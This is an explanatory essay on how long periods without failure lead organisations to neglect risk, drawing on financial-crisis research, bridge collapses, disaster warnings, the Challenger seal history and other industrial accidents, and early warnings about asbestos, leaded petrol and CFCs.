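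A warning signal based on low volatility ranked a randomly chosen pre-crisis year as riskier than a randomly chosen ordinary year 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a smaller set of countries used in earlier research, the figure was 80%, and adding credit growth raised it to 85%.

As with Mexico, cheap credit might produce both the calm and the crisis. Danielsson and colleagues controlled for interest rates and the amount of credit in the economy, using data from 37 countries since the 1960s, and low volatility still predicted crises. They also found that long calm spells came before lending booms and before banks increased their assets relative to their capital, which are the intermediate steps the theory requires. This is better evidence than a simple correlation between calm and crisis, but domestic interest rates may not capture everything that makes credit easy, such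 as the eagerness of foreign lenders.

The results also vary within the two centuries of data. Danielsson and colleagues found no significant link between 1800 and 1913. They point out that few people then owned shares and that most banks were partnerships, whose owners had different incentives. They also found no link in 24 mostly rich countries between 1967 and 2006, whether they used their own list of crises or one by the economists Christina Romer and David Romer. They attribute this to the small number of crises, since more than half of the countries had none on the Romers' list. That explanation is reasonable, but their other results suggest that the effect should be strongest in rich countries in recent decades.

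Crises often strike many countries at once, and counting each country separately can make the evidence look stronger than it is. When Danielsson and colleagues grouped the crises into 48 episodes, volatility in the five years beforehand averaged about half a point below trend, a small but statistically significant difference. Many crises must therefore have arrived without a marked calm.

None of this shows whether investors misjudged the risk or understood it and took it anyway. *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk* (Baron and Xiong, 2017) distinguishes the two using bank shareholders' returns in 20 developed economies between 1920 and 2012. Investors who recognise a risk normally pay less for a share, and so earn more on average. After rapid growth in bank lending, crashes in bank shares became more likely, yet average returns over the next one to three years were lower. After the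 fastest 5% of credit expansions, the expected three-year return was 37.3 percentage points below that of a safe investment.

Bold investors might accept a small reward for a large risk, but they would not knowingly accept an expected loss. Bankers' bonuses cannot explain the shareholders' behavior either, because the shareholders were investing their own money. The main weakness of this evidence is the small number of independent cases. The fastest 5% of expansions in 20 countries over 93 years amount to about 90 country-years, and many of those probably belong to the same few international booms.

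Baron and Xiong's result is about credit booms, so its connection to quiet periods depends on the work of Danielsson and colleagues. Baron and Xiong found the worst returns when dividend yields were low, meaning that shares were expensive relative to their dividends, which is often a sign of optimism. Danielsson and colleagues found that low volatility still predicted lending booms after they took dividend yields into account, so high share prices alone do not seem to explain the link between calm and lending booms.

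### Bridge failures thirty years apart

Engineers have a theory much like Minsky's, in which success encourages bolder designs. In his 1977 doctoral thesis, the British engineer Paul Sibly examined collapses that happened when designers extended an established method to new conditions. He and his supervisor, Alastair Walker, noticed that the major ones came about 30 years apart. The American engineer Henry Petroski, who wrote widely about failure, popularised the idea in American Scientist. Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse* lists them as the Dee bridge in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and the West Gate in 1970.

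The proposed explanation is that 30 years is roughly a generation of engineers. The people who introduce a new type of bridge are cautious because they know how little they understand it. Their successors inherit a type that has always worked and make it longer or lighter, until a force that was negligible in the early bridges brings one down.

The gaps of 32, 28, 33 and 30 years are strikingly regular. If the first and last dates were fixed and the other three fell at random in between, all four gaps would be between 28 and 33 years only about once in 4,000 tries. That calculation assumes these five failures were the only candidates, but Brady notes in *The 30-year failure cycle* that Sibly and Walker examined 143 accidents. Someone choosing five notable failures from so many is much more likely to find a regular pattern, even unintentionally.

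Petroski's prediction about a later bridge is a fairer test. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Bridge Troubled Waters*, he predicted that a major cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to its towers, would fail catastrophically in or around 2000. The closest match that year was London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that swayed sideways under its first crowds. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2006) explains that the designers had allowed for the vertical force of people's steps but overlooked the sideways force. The bridge closed within days of opening in June 2000 and reopened in February 2002, after engineers fitted dampers.

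This matches the theory's account of how designs go wrong, but the bridge did not collapse and was not cable-stayed. When a highway bridge in Minneapolis fell in 2007, Petroski told Discover that the date "might still be in the range", but that bridge was a steel truss, which was also the wrong type. A forecast is very hard to prove wrong if a closure can count as a collapse, one type of bridge can stand in for another, and the date can be seven years late.

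The 30-year interval therefore has little support. The underlying idea, that engineers push a successful design until it fails, is more plausible, but we can't tell from five collapses how often this happens. To find out, somebody would also have to count the bridge types that engineers made longer and lighter for a generation without a disaster. In some of those cases, success would have taught engineers something true about their safety margins.

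### False alarms about tornadoes and hurricanes

In a false alarm, people are warned of harm and then have a quiet day. The National Weather Service counted three-quarters of American tornado warnings in 2008 as false alarms, though the share varies across the country. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compares tornado deaths and injuries since 1986 in places with higher and lower shares of false alarms, controlling for other differences.

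Where the false-alarm rate had been one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between places, tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more. The obvious explanation is that people who have sheltered several times for nothing are slower to take shelter again.

Simmons and Sutter measured casualties, however, not how people responded to warnings. Places where tornadoes are hard to forecast may have both more false alarms and less useful warnings when a tornado does come. Houses there may also be weaker in ways the statistics don't measure. Later research on how people respond to tornado warnings has had mixed results.

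*Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998), the study of Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, found little effect of this kind. This need not contradict the tornado result, because the study covered a single false alarm, whereas Simmons and Sutter compared places with different false-alarm rates. People also have days to follow a hurricane's approach and judge for themselves, but they may have only minutes with a tornado, so their response depends more on whether they trust the warning.

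The two studies also used different kinds of evidence. People explaining why they stayed or left may not realise, or want to admit, how much an earlier false alarm affected them. Casualty figures avoid that problem but don't show why people acted as they did. A study that recorded both the warnings each household had received and whether its members took shelter at the next one would be more convincing than either.

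### Which near misses airlines learn from

Airlines can learn more from quiet years than homeowners can, because they keep records of incidents in which nobody was hurt. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) studied whether airlines use these records, and whether a very safe industry can keep improving when it has so few accidents to learn from. According to The Enterprise's *BYU study*, they examined the safety records of 64 commercial airlines between 1990 and 2007.

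The airlines' safety improved after their own accidents and after accidents at other airlines. After near misses, it improved only when the signs of danger had been obvious. This fits the experiments in which people's response to a near miss depended on whether they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. It also suggests that trained staff and formal reporting systems do not remove the problem, at least for incidents that look harmless.

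Some of the improvement after an airline's own accident could be due to chance. If 64 airlines all had the same constant risk, those that happened to have an accident one year would usually have a better record the next, even if they had changed nothing. This effect cannot explain why airlines improved after other companies' accidents. New rules from regulators might explain it, since they would apply to every airline.

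Ignoring a near miss that looks harmless may also be sensible. The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) quotes a press release in which Madsen said that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of flights, and that very few of these errors lead to an accident. No airline could investigate all of them thoroughly. The Georgetown McDonough School of Business quotes an international definition that counts any occurrence, other than an accident, that "affected or could have affected" the safety of a flight. A category this broad must include many events that were never close to disaster. Airlines need a way to find the few harmless-looking incidents that could have ended badly, and recording which barrier kept each one from becoming an accident would help.

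### How the data bear on the four claims

Evidence from several fields supports the claim that quiet makes people less watchful, but in most of them the calm may not be the cause, or the response may be reasonable. Flood insurance coverage declines partly because people move, and many who drop it may be saving money on an expensive policy. The bank shareholders are the clearest case of people relaxing more than the evidence justified, because their losses show how large the mistake was.

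Only the financial studies provide direct evidence on whether calm raises the risk. They support the claim for modern banking, but the effect is hard to find in some of the samples where it should be clearest. Something similar may happen behind flood defences. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues cite the geographer Gilbert White's observation that levees encourage people to build on the land behind them, so a flood that overtops the levees does more damage. This would not make floods more likely, and the insurance records do not test the effect.

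The insurance studies also cannot show how much a quiet period reveals about risk, because Gallagher assumed that each community's chance of flooding stayed the same. Danielsson and colleagues do show that a calm stock market can be a poor guide to the safety of banks. None of the studies compares how fast harm develops with how fast people respond, which would require a record of who knew what, and when, in the months or hours before a failure.

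## Accident investigations and the years before failure

Accident investigators can demand memos and question people under oath, so they often learn who knew about a danger and when. In the 1970s, the British sociologist Barry Turner read 84 official reports on British accidents and disasters to see what had preceded them. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he called the years before a disaster the "incubation period", when people overlook or misread a growing number of events that contradict their beliefs about a hazard. One of Turner's cases was Aberfan, a Welsh village where a heap of mining waste slid onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people. Heaps in the area had slid before, yet the National Coal Board had no policy on where or how to build them.

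In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan described how breaches of safety norms can stop alarming people and come to seem normal because nothing bad followed. She called this the normalization of deviance. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues explain in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (2023) that each breach people accept becomes the standard by which they judge the next one.

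Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, draw four conditions for this process from Vaughan and later writers:

- Production pressure: deadlines and costs make safety checks look like delays.
- False assurance from past success: people treat each uneventful use as proof that the next one will be safe.
- Information that does not reach decision-makers: somebody knows about the danger, but the knowledge gets lost or diluted on its way up. Vaughan called this structural secrecy, because it can happen without anyone hiding anything.
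- Weakened independent oversight: the people who should check the work come to rely on those who do it.

### The seals on the Shuttle's boosters

Each of the Space Shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments full of solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings, a main ring and a backup, sealed each joint between segments, and putty kept the burning gas away from them. Morton Thiokol built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Thiokol's designers expected the pressure at ignition to squeeze the joints shut, but in a 1977 test a joint opened by about a twentieth of an inch.

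A Marshall engineer wrote that year that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable", according to the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident. Thiokol's engineers did not think the test proved there was a serious problem, and the design stayed the same. In December 1982, Marshall's managers formally accepted that the backup ring might not seal if the main one failed, and that such a leak could destroy the Shuttle. NASA's rules required a working backup, so officials signed a waiver the following March, days before the sixth flight. One of them later recalled that people had considered the boosters "one of the least worrisome things we had".

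The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. The table shows some of the flights on which it did. (The nozzle joint is at the bottom of each booster.)

| Flight | Joint temperature | What engineers found | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | 70°F | Gas had eroded a main ring by 0.053 inches | Nobody raised it at the review for the next flight |
| 6th, April 1983 | 67°F | Signs of heat on the main rings in both nozzle joints | Nobody raised it at the review for the next flight |
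| 10th, February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion in a segment joint and a nozzle joint | NASA cleared the next flight and accepted that some erosion might occur |
| 15th, January 1985 | 53°F | Gas had passed the main ring in two segment joints, and heat had reached a backup ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but acceptable" |
| 17th, April 1985 | 75°F | A main ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed, and gas had eroded the backup | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, and its booster manager waived it for six flights in a row |
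| 22nd, October 1985 | 75°F | Gas had passed the main ring in two segment joints | Nobody raised it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| 24th, January 1986 | 58°F | Erosion in a segment joint and both nozzle joints affected | Challenger took off 16 days later |

Engineers found damage or signs of heat in these joints on two of the first nine flights (the boosters from one flight sank) and on 12 of the next 15. The rise came after technicians began testing the seals with air at higher pressure. They made the change because at lower pressure the putty could hide a ring that did not seal. But the stronger test could blow holes in the putty, and these holes then guided hot gas onto the rings. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as the test pressure increased from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch. Engineers at Thiokol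 and NASA knew about the holes and kept the stronger test.

They also justified flying by calculating that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, while a ring in the laboratory still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. The deepest erosion in any segment joint was still the 0.053 inches from the second flight, so anyone who watched only that figure saw no change for the worse in four years. But on the 17th flight, the main ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joints, he should have doubted it for the segment joints too. The calculation applied only to rings that sealed, and Mulloy answered that the nozzle ring never had. He said that a stronger pressure test, already in use on the segment joints,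 would catch any other ring that failed to seal.

Vaughan's theory fits the way the reviews changed. By 1985, managers were asking whether new damage was within their past experience, which included only damage that had not destroyed a Shuttle. But some engineers never came to see the damage as normal. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his management of "a catastrophe of the highest order", and in October a colleague began a report on the repair effort with the word "HELP!" In December, another Thiokol engineer proposed closing the file on the seals although the repair was unfinished. He later told the Commission that he did so because he was asked to.

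The managers who approved launches knew less. After the 15th flight, Marshall reviewed an 18-page analysis that warned that cold had made leaks more likely. The version presented at the top-level review was one page long and did not mention temperature. The most senior managers also did not know about the launch constraint or its six waivers. Poor communication is only a partial explanation, though, because NASA headquarters received a detailed briefing in August 1985 that the Commission thought should have led to repairs before the next flight.

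Independent checks had also weakened. The Commission found that Marshall's head of reliability reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One spent a quarter of their time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F at Challenger's launch time the next morning. The coldest joints on any earlier Shuttle flight had been at 53°F, so none of the 24 safe flights had tested the joints' seals at freezing temperatures.

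In a teleconference with NASA that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting to launch until the joints were at 53°F or warmer. In one of their tests, a squeezed ring at 100°F expanded fast enough to stay in contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. A joint had to seal within a fraction of a second. But the test also suggested trouble at 75°F, and Shuttles had flown safely at that temperature. Someone also pointed out that gas had passed a ring on the 22nd flight, which was warm.

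Before Challenger's last launch, managers looked for a link with temperature only among the flights with damage. The seven flights with damage or heat in a segment joint had launched at 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage or heat in these joints, compared with three of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered. (The Rogers Commission gave the second figure as three in 20 because it included a flight whose boosters sank.) If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones about once in 250 tries.

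All four cold flights came after the stronger pressure test was introduced, so the test, rather than the cold, could have caused their damage. But among the 15 flights with the stronger test, all four cold ones had damage or signs of heat, compared with two of the 11 warm ones. If temperature made no difference, a result like this would occur by chance about once in 90 tries. This is good evidence of a link, though anyone making the calculation today already knows to look at temperature. The managers left out the undamaged flights, which is the same kind of error as studying only disasters.

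George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a temperature rule on the eve of a launch, which might force the Shuttle to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately, and their discussion lasted about 30 minutes. Boisjoly and a colleague argued again for a delay. The senior manager then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol recommended a launch.

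Lund later told the Commission that contractors normally had to show that they were ready to fly, but that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". An engineer who believes that a seal has a 10% chance of failing can't prove either that it will hold or that it will fail, so whichever side has to supply the proof will lose the argument. Feynman, who sat on the Commission, noted that nobody could have proved that the cold would make every joint fail, because five of Challenger's joints held. The sixth leaked, and the Shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

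Nobody had thought to invite a safety officer to the teleconference. Mulloy phoned the Shuttle programme's manager at about 11:30 that night to say that bad weather might delay the ships that retrieved the boosters, but did not mention the argument about the seals. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the people who made the final decision would have chosen to launch if they had known all the facts.

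The Commission thought NASA and Thiokol had accepted a rising risk because they "got away with it last time". *Power to Explore*, NASA's own history of Marshall, says the Commission found that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to prevent a predictable accident. Vaughan was more forgiving, and saw competent people who followed the rules and sincerely thought the launch was safe. The paperwork supports her view of the managers, who recorded the damage, tested its limits and signed waivers openly, but it supports her view of Thiokol less well, because engineers there were still arguing against the launch the night before.

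### Three Mile Island, Deepwater Horizon and the 737 MAX

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at only 9% power, and they found the valve in time. In February 1978, an engineer at the company that had supplied the reactor wrote that the operators had been lucky, and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. It still had not done so in March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake with a reactor near full power and about half of its core melted.

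President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident, led by John Kemeny, concluded that years without any known injury to the public had turned a belief that nuclear plants were safe enough into a conviction. It said this explained why people had not taken steps that could have prevented the accident. Barkett and colleagues put more weight on operators' improvised fixes for small faults, which they say had built up over years. But the reactor had been in commercial service for only three months, so the reassuring safety record came largely from other plants. The belief was partly right, since the containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside and the public received very little radiation.

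On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and Transocean visited the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that Transocean owned in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. That night gas burst out of the well, and the explosion killed 11 people. Most such injuries come from falls, dropped tools and trapped fingers, while a blowout happens when the crew loses control of the pressure in the well. If crews that control wells badly avoid falls just as well as other crews, seven years without such an injury should not change an estimate of the risk of a blowout.

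Better evidence of the danger was available before the Deepwater Horizon exploded. Hours earlier, the crew tested the seal at the bottom of the well. The pressure in the drill pipe should have stayed at zero, but it kept rising, and the crew accepted an explanation that made it seem harmless. Four months before the explosion, gas had entered the well of another Transocean rig in the North Sea during similar work, after a test that seemed successful. That crew closed the well just in time. The presidential commission on the spill reported that, by Transocean's own account, the Deepwater Horizon's crew never received the lessons from that incident. Transocean later told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety. It could make this claim because its main safety measure counted injuries.

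Trust in the Boeing 737 MAX came from a record set mostly by other aircraft. Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down, and over time its engineers gave the software more power and let it rely on a single sensor. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), Boeing offered regulators the system's success on a military tanker as sufficient evidence of safety, although the two versions differed in important ways. The tanker's version, for example, compared two sensors. According to Barkett and colleagues, decades of mostly successful cooperation had led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to rely on trust instead of independent checks. Boeing's employees did much of the safety analysis on the agency's behalf, and FAA managers overruled some of their own engineers.

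In October 2018, a faulty sensor caused software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia to push the plane's nose down. The crew switched off the motor the software was using and landed safely, but did not record this in the log. The next morning a different crew took off in the same plane and it crashed, killing all 189 people on board. FAA analysts then estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Less than five months after the first crash, before the new software was ready, a second crash, in Ethiopia, killed 157 people.

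### What failures alone can't show

Kroll and colleagues argue that disasters that look like freak accidents usually involve hazards that people knew about and did not act on. The cases here fit that description, but many organisations that never have a disaster might also fail to act on known hazards. The Shuttle had hundreds of parts whose failure could destroy it, and an investigator in 1985 would have had to pick out the booster seals from among them.

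Suppose that ten of 100 plants have a disaster, and that investigators find all ten had drifted into normalized deviance. If 60 of the other 90 plants have also drifted, a drifting plant has a 14% chance of disaster, not much more than the 10% for all plants. If only ten of the 90 have drifted, the chance is 50%. Investigators who visit only the ten ruined plants will write the same reports in both cases. Barkett and colleagues concede that their three cases show how drift works, "not how often they end in failure".

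The review by Sedlar and colleagues does not fill this gap. They searched four databases in 2021, found 147 publications and kept 33 on safety in high-risk industries such as healthcare, aviation and oil, leaving out those that discussed only the Shuttle. The main themes were the gradual acceptance of risk, production pressure, organisational culture and a lack of bad consequences. But they describe most of this literature as conceptual, and they did not grade its quality. They also searched for the names of the theory, so they could easily have missed studies that found no drift or called it something else. The review shows that writers in many industries find the idea useful. Barkett and colleagues overstate this when they cite the review as consistent evidence from every industry examined.

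A fall in reported problems is just as hard to interpret. Sedlar and colleagues describe research by Dillon, Tinsley and two co-authors, who found that reports of Shuttle anomalies declined before Challenger and again before the loss of Columbia in 2003. They suggest that people had stopped seeing some faults as anomalies. On Columbia, a piece of insulating foam broke off and punctured a wing. Foam had come loose on at least 30 earlier missions, and months before the accident NASA had downgraded one case from an anomaly to an "action item". Still, reports would also decline if engineers were repairing the faults.

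The timing of rule changes can help distinguish learning from drift. Discussing AI companies, Barkett and colleagues suggest that a learning organisation will change its rules after new safety information, while a drifting one will change them in response to competition. This test gives a mixed result for the booster seals. Marshall raised its estimate of how much erosion a ring could survive from 0.095 to 0.125 inches after new tests, which looks like learning. The waiver of March 1983 looks more like drift, because two NASA managers told investigators that it was meant to let the sixth flight go ahead, though the official who approved it denied this.

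Observing ordinary work would be even better. According to Madsen, airline crews make potentially hazardous errors on most flights, so deviations seem very common in work that ends safely.

### Can an organisation stay alert?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. In these systems, parts affect one another in ways that operators can't foresee, and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel went out when the relief valve received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed when it was stuck open. Perrow thought extra safeguards can make matters worse because they add more parts to misunderstand. By "normal" he meant that accidents are built into such systems, whether or not they happen often.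 Challenger does not fit his theory well, since engineers had known for years which part could fail and how.

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that seemed to run dangerous systems, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, with very few accidents. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations. The psychologist Karl Weick, who developed the idea, described reliability as a "dynamic non-event", meaning that nothing happens because people keep making small corrections. He said these organisations treat small failures as signs of larger ones, distrust simple explanations and let whoever knows most make the decision, whatever their rank. On one carrier, a seaman reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The officers diverted the planes in the air until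 someone found the tool, and the next day they held a ceremony to commend the seaman.

This research has the opposite selection problem from accident investigations, because the researchers chose organisations with good records. Someone looking for a model of reliability might have picked NASA in 1985 or the Deepwater Horizon in 2009. To show that the habits Weick describes prevent accidents, researchers would need to find that similar organisations that failed had those habits less often.

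In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested normal accident theory and high-reliability theory on the American nuclear arsenal, which had gone through the Cold War without an accidental nuclear explosion. That record seemed to favour high-reliability theory, but he found a long series of near misses in the archives. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway by driving towards them and flashing his lights.

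Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better. The military had often failed to learn from near misses, because officers protected their units from blame and secrecy kept reports from spreading. But the fighters stayed on the ground, and someone from the other school could count the arrival of the officer in the car as the kind of correction Weick had in mind. One incident can't show whether his arrival was luck or good organisation, because that depends on how often someone would have stopped the planes in the same situation.

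No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, in more than 4,000 reactor-years of operation. During that time, the industry set up a body to inspect its plants and share reports of small incidents. By the rule of three, this record rules out a risk above about 1 in 1,300 per reactor per year. With roughly 95 reactors, a risk at that limit would still mean a meltdown about every 14 years on average. The period also included at least one serious near miss. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the pressure. The plant's staff had known about acid deposits on the lid for years.

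## Case histories of warnings about earlier technologies

The engineers who worried about the Shuttle's seals worked for the companies and agencies taking the risk. But when a whole technology is new, the first warning often comes from an outsider with little data, and decades may pass before anyone knows whether the warning was right. The six cases below are all famous, so they can show what happens to a warning but not how often warnings come true.

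### Asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of the first women to inspect British factories, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. Her evidence included some cases that doctors blamed on the work and a microscope examination showing that the dust was jagged and sharp like glass. According to Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, officials ignored her report and two similar ones by women inspectors in 1909 and 1910, although nobody had refuted them.

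A year after Deane's report, a London doctor named Montague Murray saw a 33-year-old man with lung disease who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man said that his nine fellow workers in the dustiest room had all died at around 30. Even if one young worker in five normally died over such a period, which is probably too high an estimate, all nine would die by chance in only about one workroom in two million. Patients misremember, and doctors tend to hear the strangest stories. An official could have checked this one against death records, but nobody did.

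Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906. He added that he had heard factories now took considerable trouble to control dust, so the disease was less likely than before. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

For most of the twentieth century, people answered warnings about asbestos by saying that the disease came from past, dustier conditions. This is very hard to refute because asbestos diseases develop so slowly. Suppose a factory halves its dust every ten years and the disease takes 25 years to appear. Today's patients breathed almost six times as much dust as today's workers do. The managers can blame these cases on past conditions, and nobody will know for another 25 years whether they are right. By then the dust will be lower again, and they can say the same thing. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna".

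Healthy survivors were also reassuring. Deane pointed out in 1898 that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive on it. When Gee visited asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers told him about the pensioners who came to the annual party, a group that excluded everyone who had died of asbestos diseases.

The official quiet period on asbestos lasted 32 years, until a government study in 1930 found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of workers with at least 20 years' service and in none with less than four. Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust rules the next year, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process and led to just two prosecutions by 1968.

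In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at a Rochdale asbestos factory had ten times the expected rate of lung cancer. The company's directors had tried to suppress his findings. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, after finding earlier exposure in 45 of 47 patients. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the cancer, which appeared about 40 years later. Even so, *The Lancet* argued in 1967 that asbestos could save more lives than it could possibly endanger. Murray (1990), in *Asbestos*, still considered it useful if properly controlled. Britain adopted a ban on all asbestos in 1998, when the cancers it caused were killing around 3,000 people there a year.

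In *Too little too late*, the historian Peter Bartrip argues that this account is unfair to the early officials, because there were only isolated references to the danger before the late 1920s and critics have pieced them together with hindsight. He is right that the evidence of 1898 was thin. Deane herself wrote that reliable death statistics for a single factory were practically unattainable in the time she had. But the inquiry of 1906 had a specific claim that it could have investigated, and by 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada had seen enough to refuse cover to asbestos workers. Bartrip's objection also doesn't apply to the period after 1930, when most of the exposure took place. A study for Greenpeace estimated that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 of the Netherlands' 52,600 victims.

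### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. Doctors already knew that lead was a poison. In October 1924 five workers died and dozens fell ill at a New Jersey refinery that made the compound. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that the greater danger was to the public. He predicted that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before anyone noticed. Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial poisons at Harvard, argued that some people got lead poisoning wherever industry used lead, and that nobody could supervise a whole country the way one might supervise a factory.

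The manufacturers replied that the workers had handled the concentrated compound, which was diluted more than a thousandfold in petrol. Their medical adviser, Robert Kehoe, maintained that the body could cope with small amounts of lead and that critics should produce evidence of harm. Sales stopped in 1925 while a government committee examined about 250 drivers and garage workers. After about seven months the committee reported no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed. It also said that longer use might reveal harm that took longer to develop and asked for further studies, but the government left most of that research to the industry.

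A study of 250 adults over seven months could have detected acute poisoning, but not a disease that takes ten years to develop. It also could not have detected a small loss of intelligence in children, because the committee examined no children. The study was weak evidence that the public was safe, but for about 40 years people treated it as strong evidence.

Research on a different subject began to end the quiet period. Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had measured the age of the Earth from lead in meteorites, kept finding his samples contaminated with modern lead. In 1965 he argued that ordinary Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount. Kehoe had taken the lead levels of ordinary people as normal, but comparing people with their neighbours reveals very little if everyone has been exposed. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their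 baby teeth scored about four points lower on intelligence tests. Critics disputed his statistics, but later studies reached similar conclusions.

By then American drivers were already switching to unleaded petrol, partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that most new cars had from 1975 to reduce smog. Between the late 1970s and around 1990, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by almost 80%. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, about 70 years after Henderson's warning. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

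### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley also helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and later in spray cans. They seemed ideal because they don't burn, don't poison anyone and react with almost nothing. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, explained why this could be dangerous. Since nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

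Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged, so it can repeat the cycle many thousands of times. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so more people would get skin cancer if there were less ozone.

Manufacturers replied that ozone depletion was a theory and that nobody had measured any loss, which was true. The forecasts also kept changing. In 1979 the American National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 16%, but in 1984 it put it at only 2–4%. Anyone following the forecasts had good reason to worry less just before the bad news arrived.

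The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, four years after Molina and Rowland warned that the chemicals would destroy ozone and before anyone had measured any harm. The quiet lasted until 1985, 11 years after the warning, when the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over its Halley Bay station had fallen by more than a third. An American satellite had recorded the low values too, but the software had flagged them as probable errors. Molina and Rowland had been right about the cause, but nobody had predicted a hole over Antarctica. The models had left out the reactions on the surface of icy clouds that produced it.

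In September 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet proved what caused the ozone hole over Antarctica and were still flying instruments into it that month to find out. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover around 2066.

Even the ozone case included a premature warning. Reason's *Bad News Bearers* (1993) describes a NASA press conference in February 1992 at which scientists predicted an ozone hole over the Northern Hemisphere, but none opened that spring. Arctic ozone did fall exceptionally low in 2011 and 2020, so the forecast may have been early rather than baseless. Still, people who had read the newspapers in 1992 had some reason to feel misled.

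### Nuclear fission

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected power from splitting atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech the next day, and by his own account he thought of a way to do it while crossing a street. Neutrons have no electric charge, so they can enter a nucleus easily. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction would cause two more. With fast neutrons, the reaction would reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium after about 81 doublings, in less than a millionth of a second.

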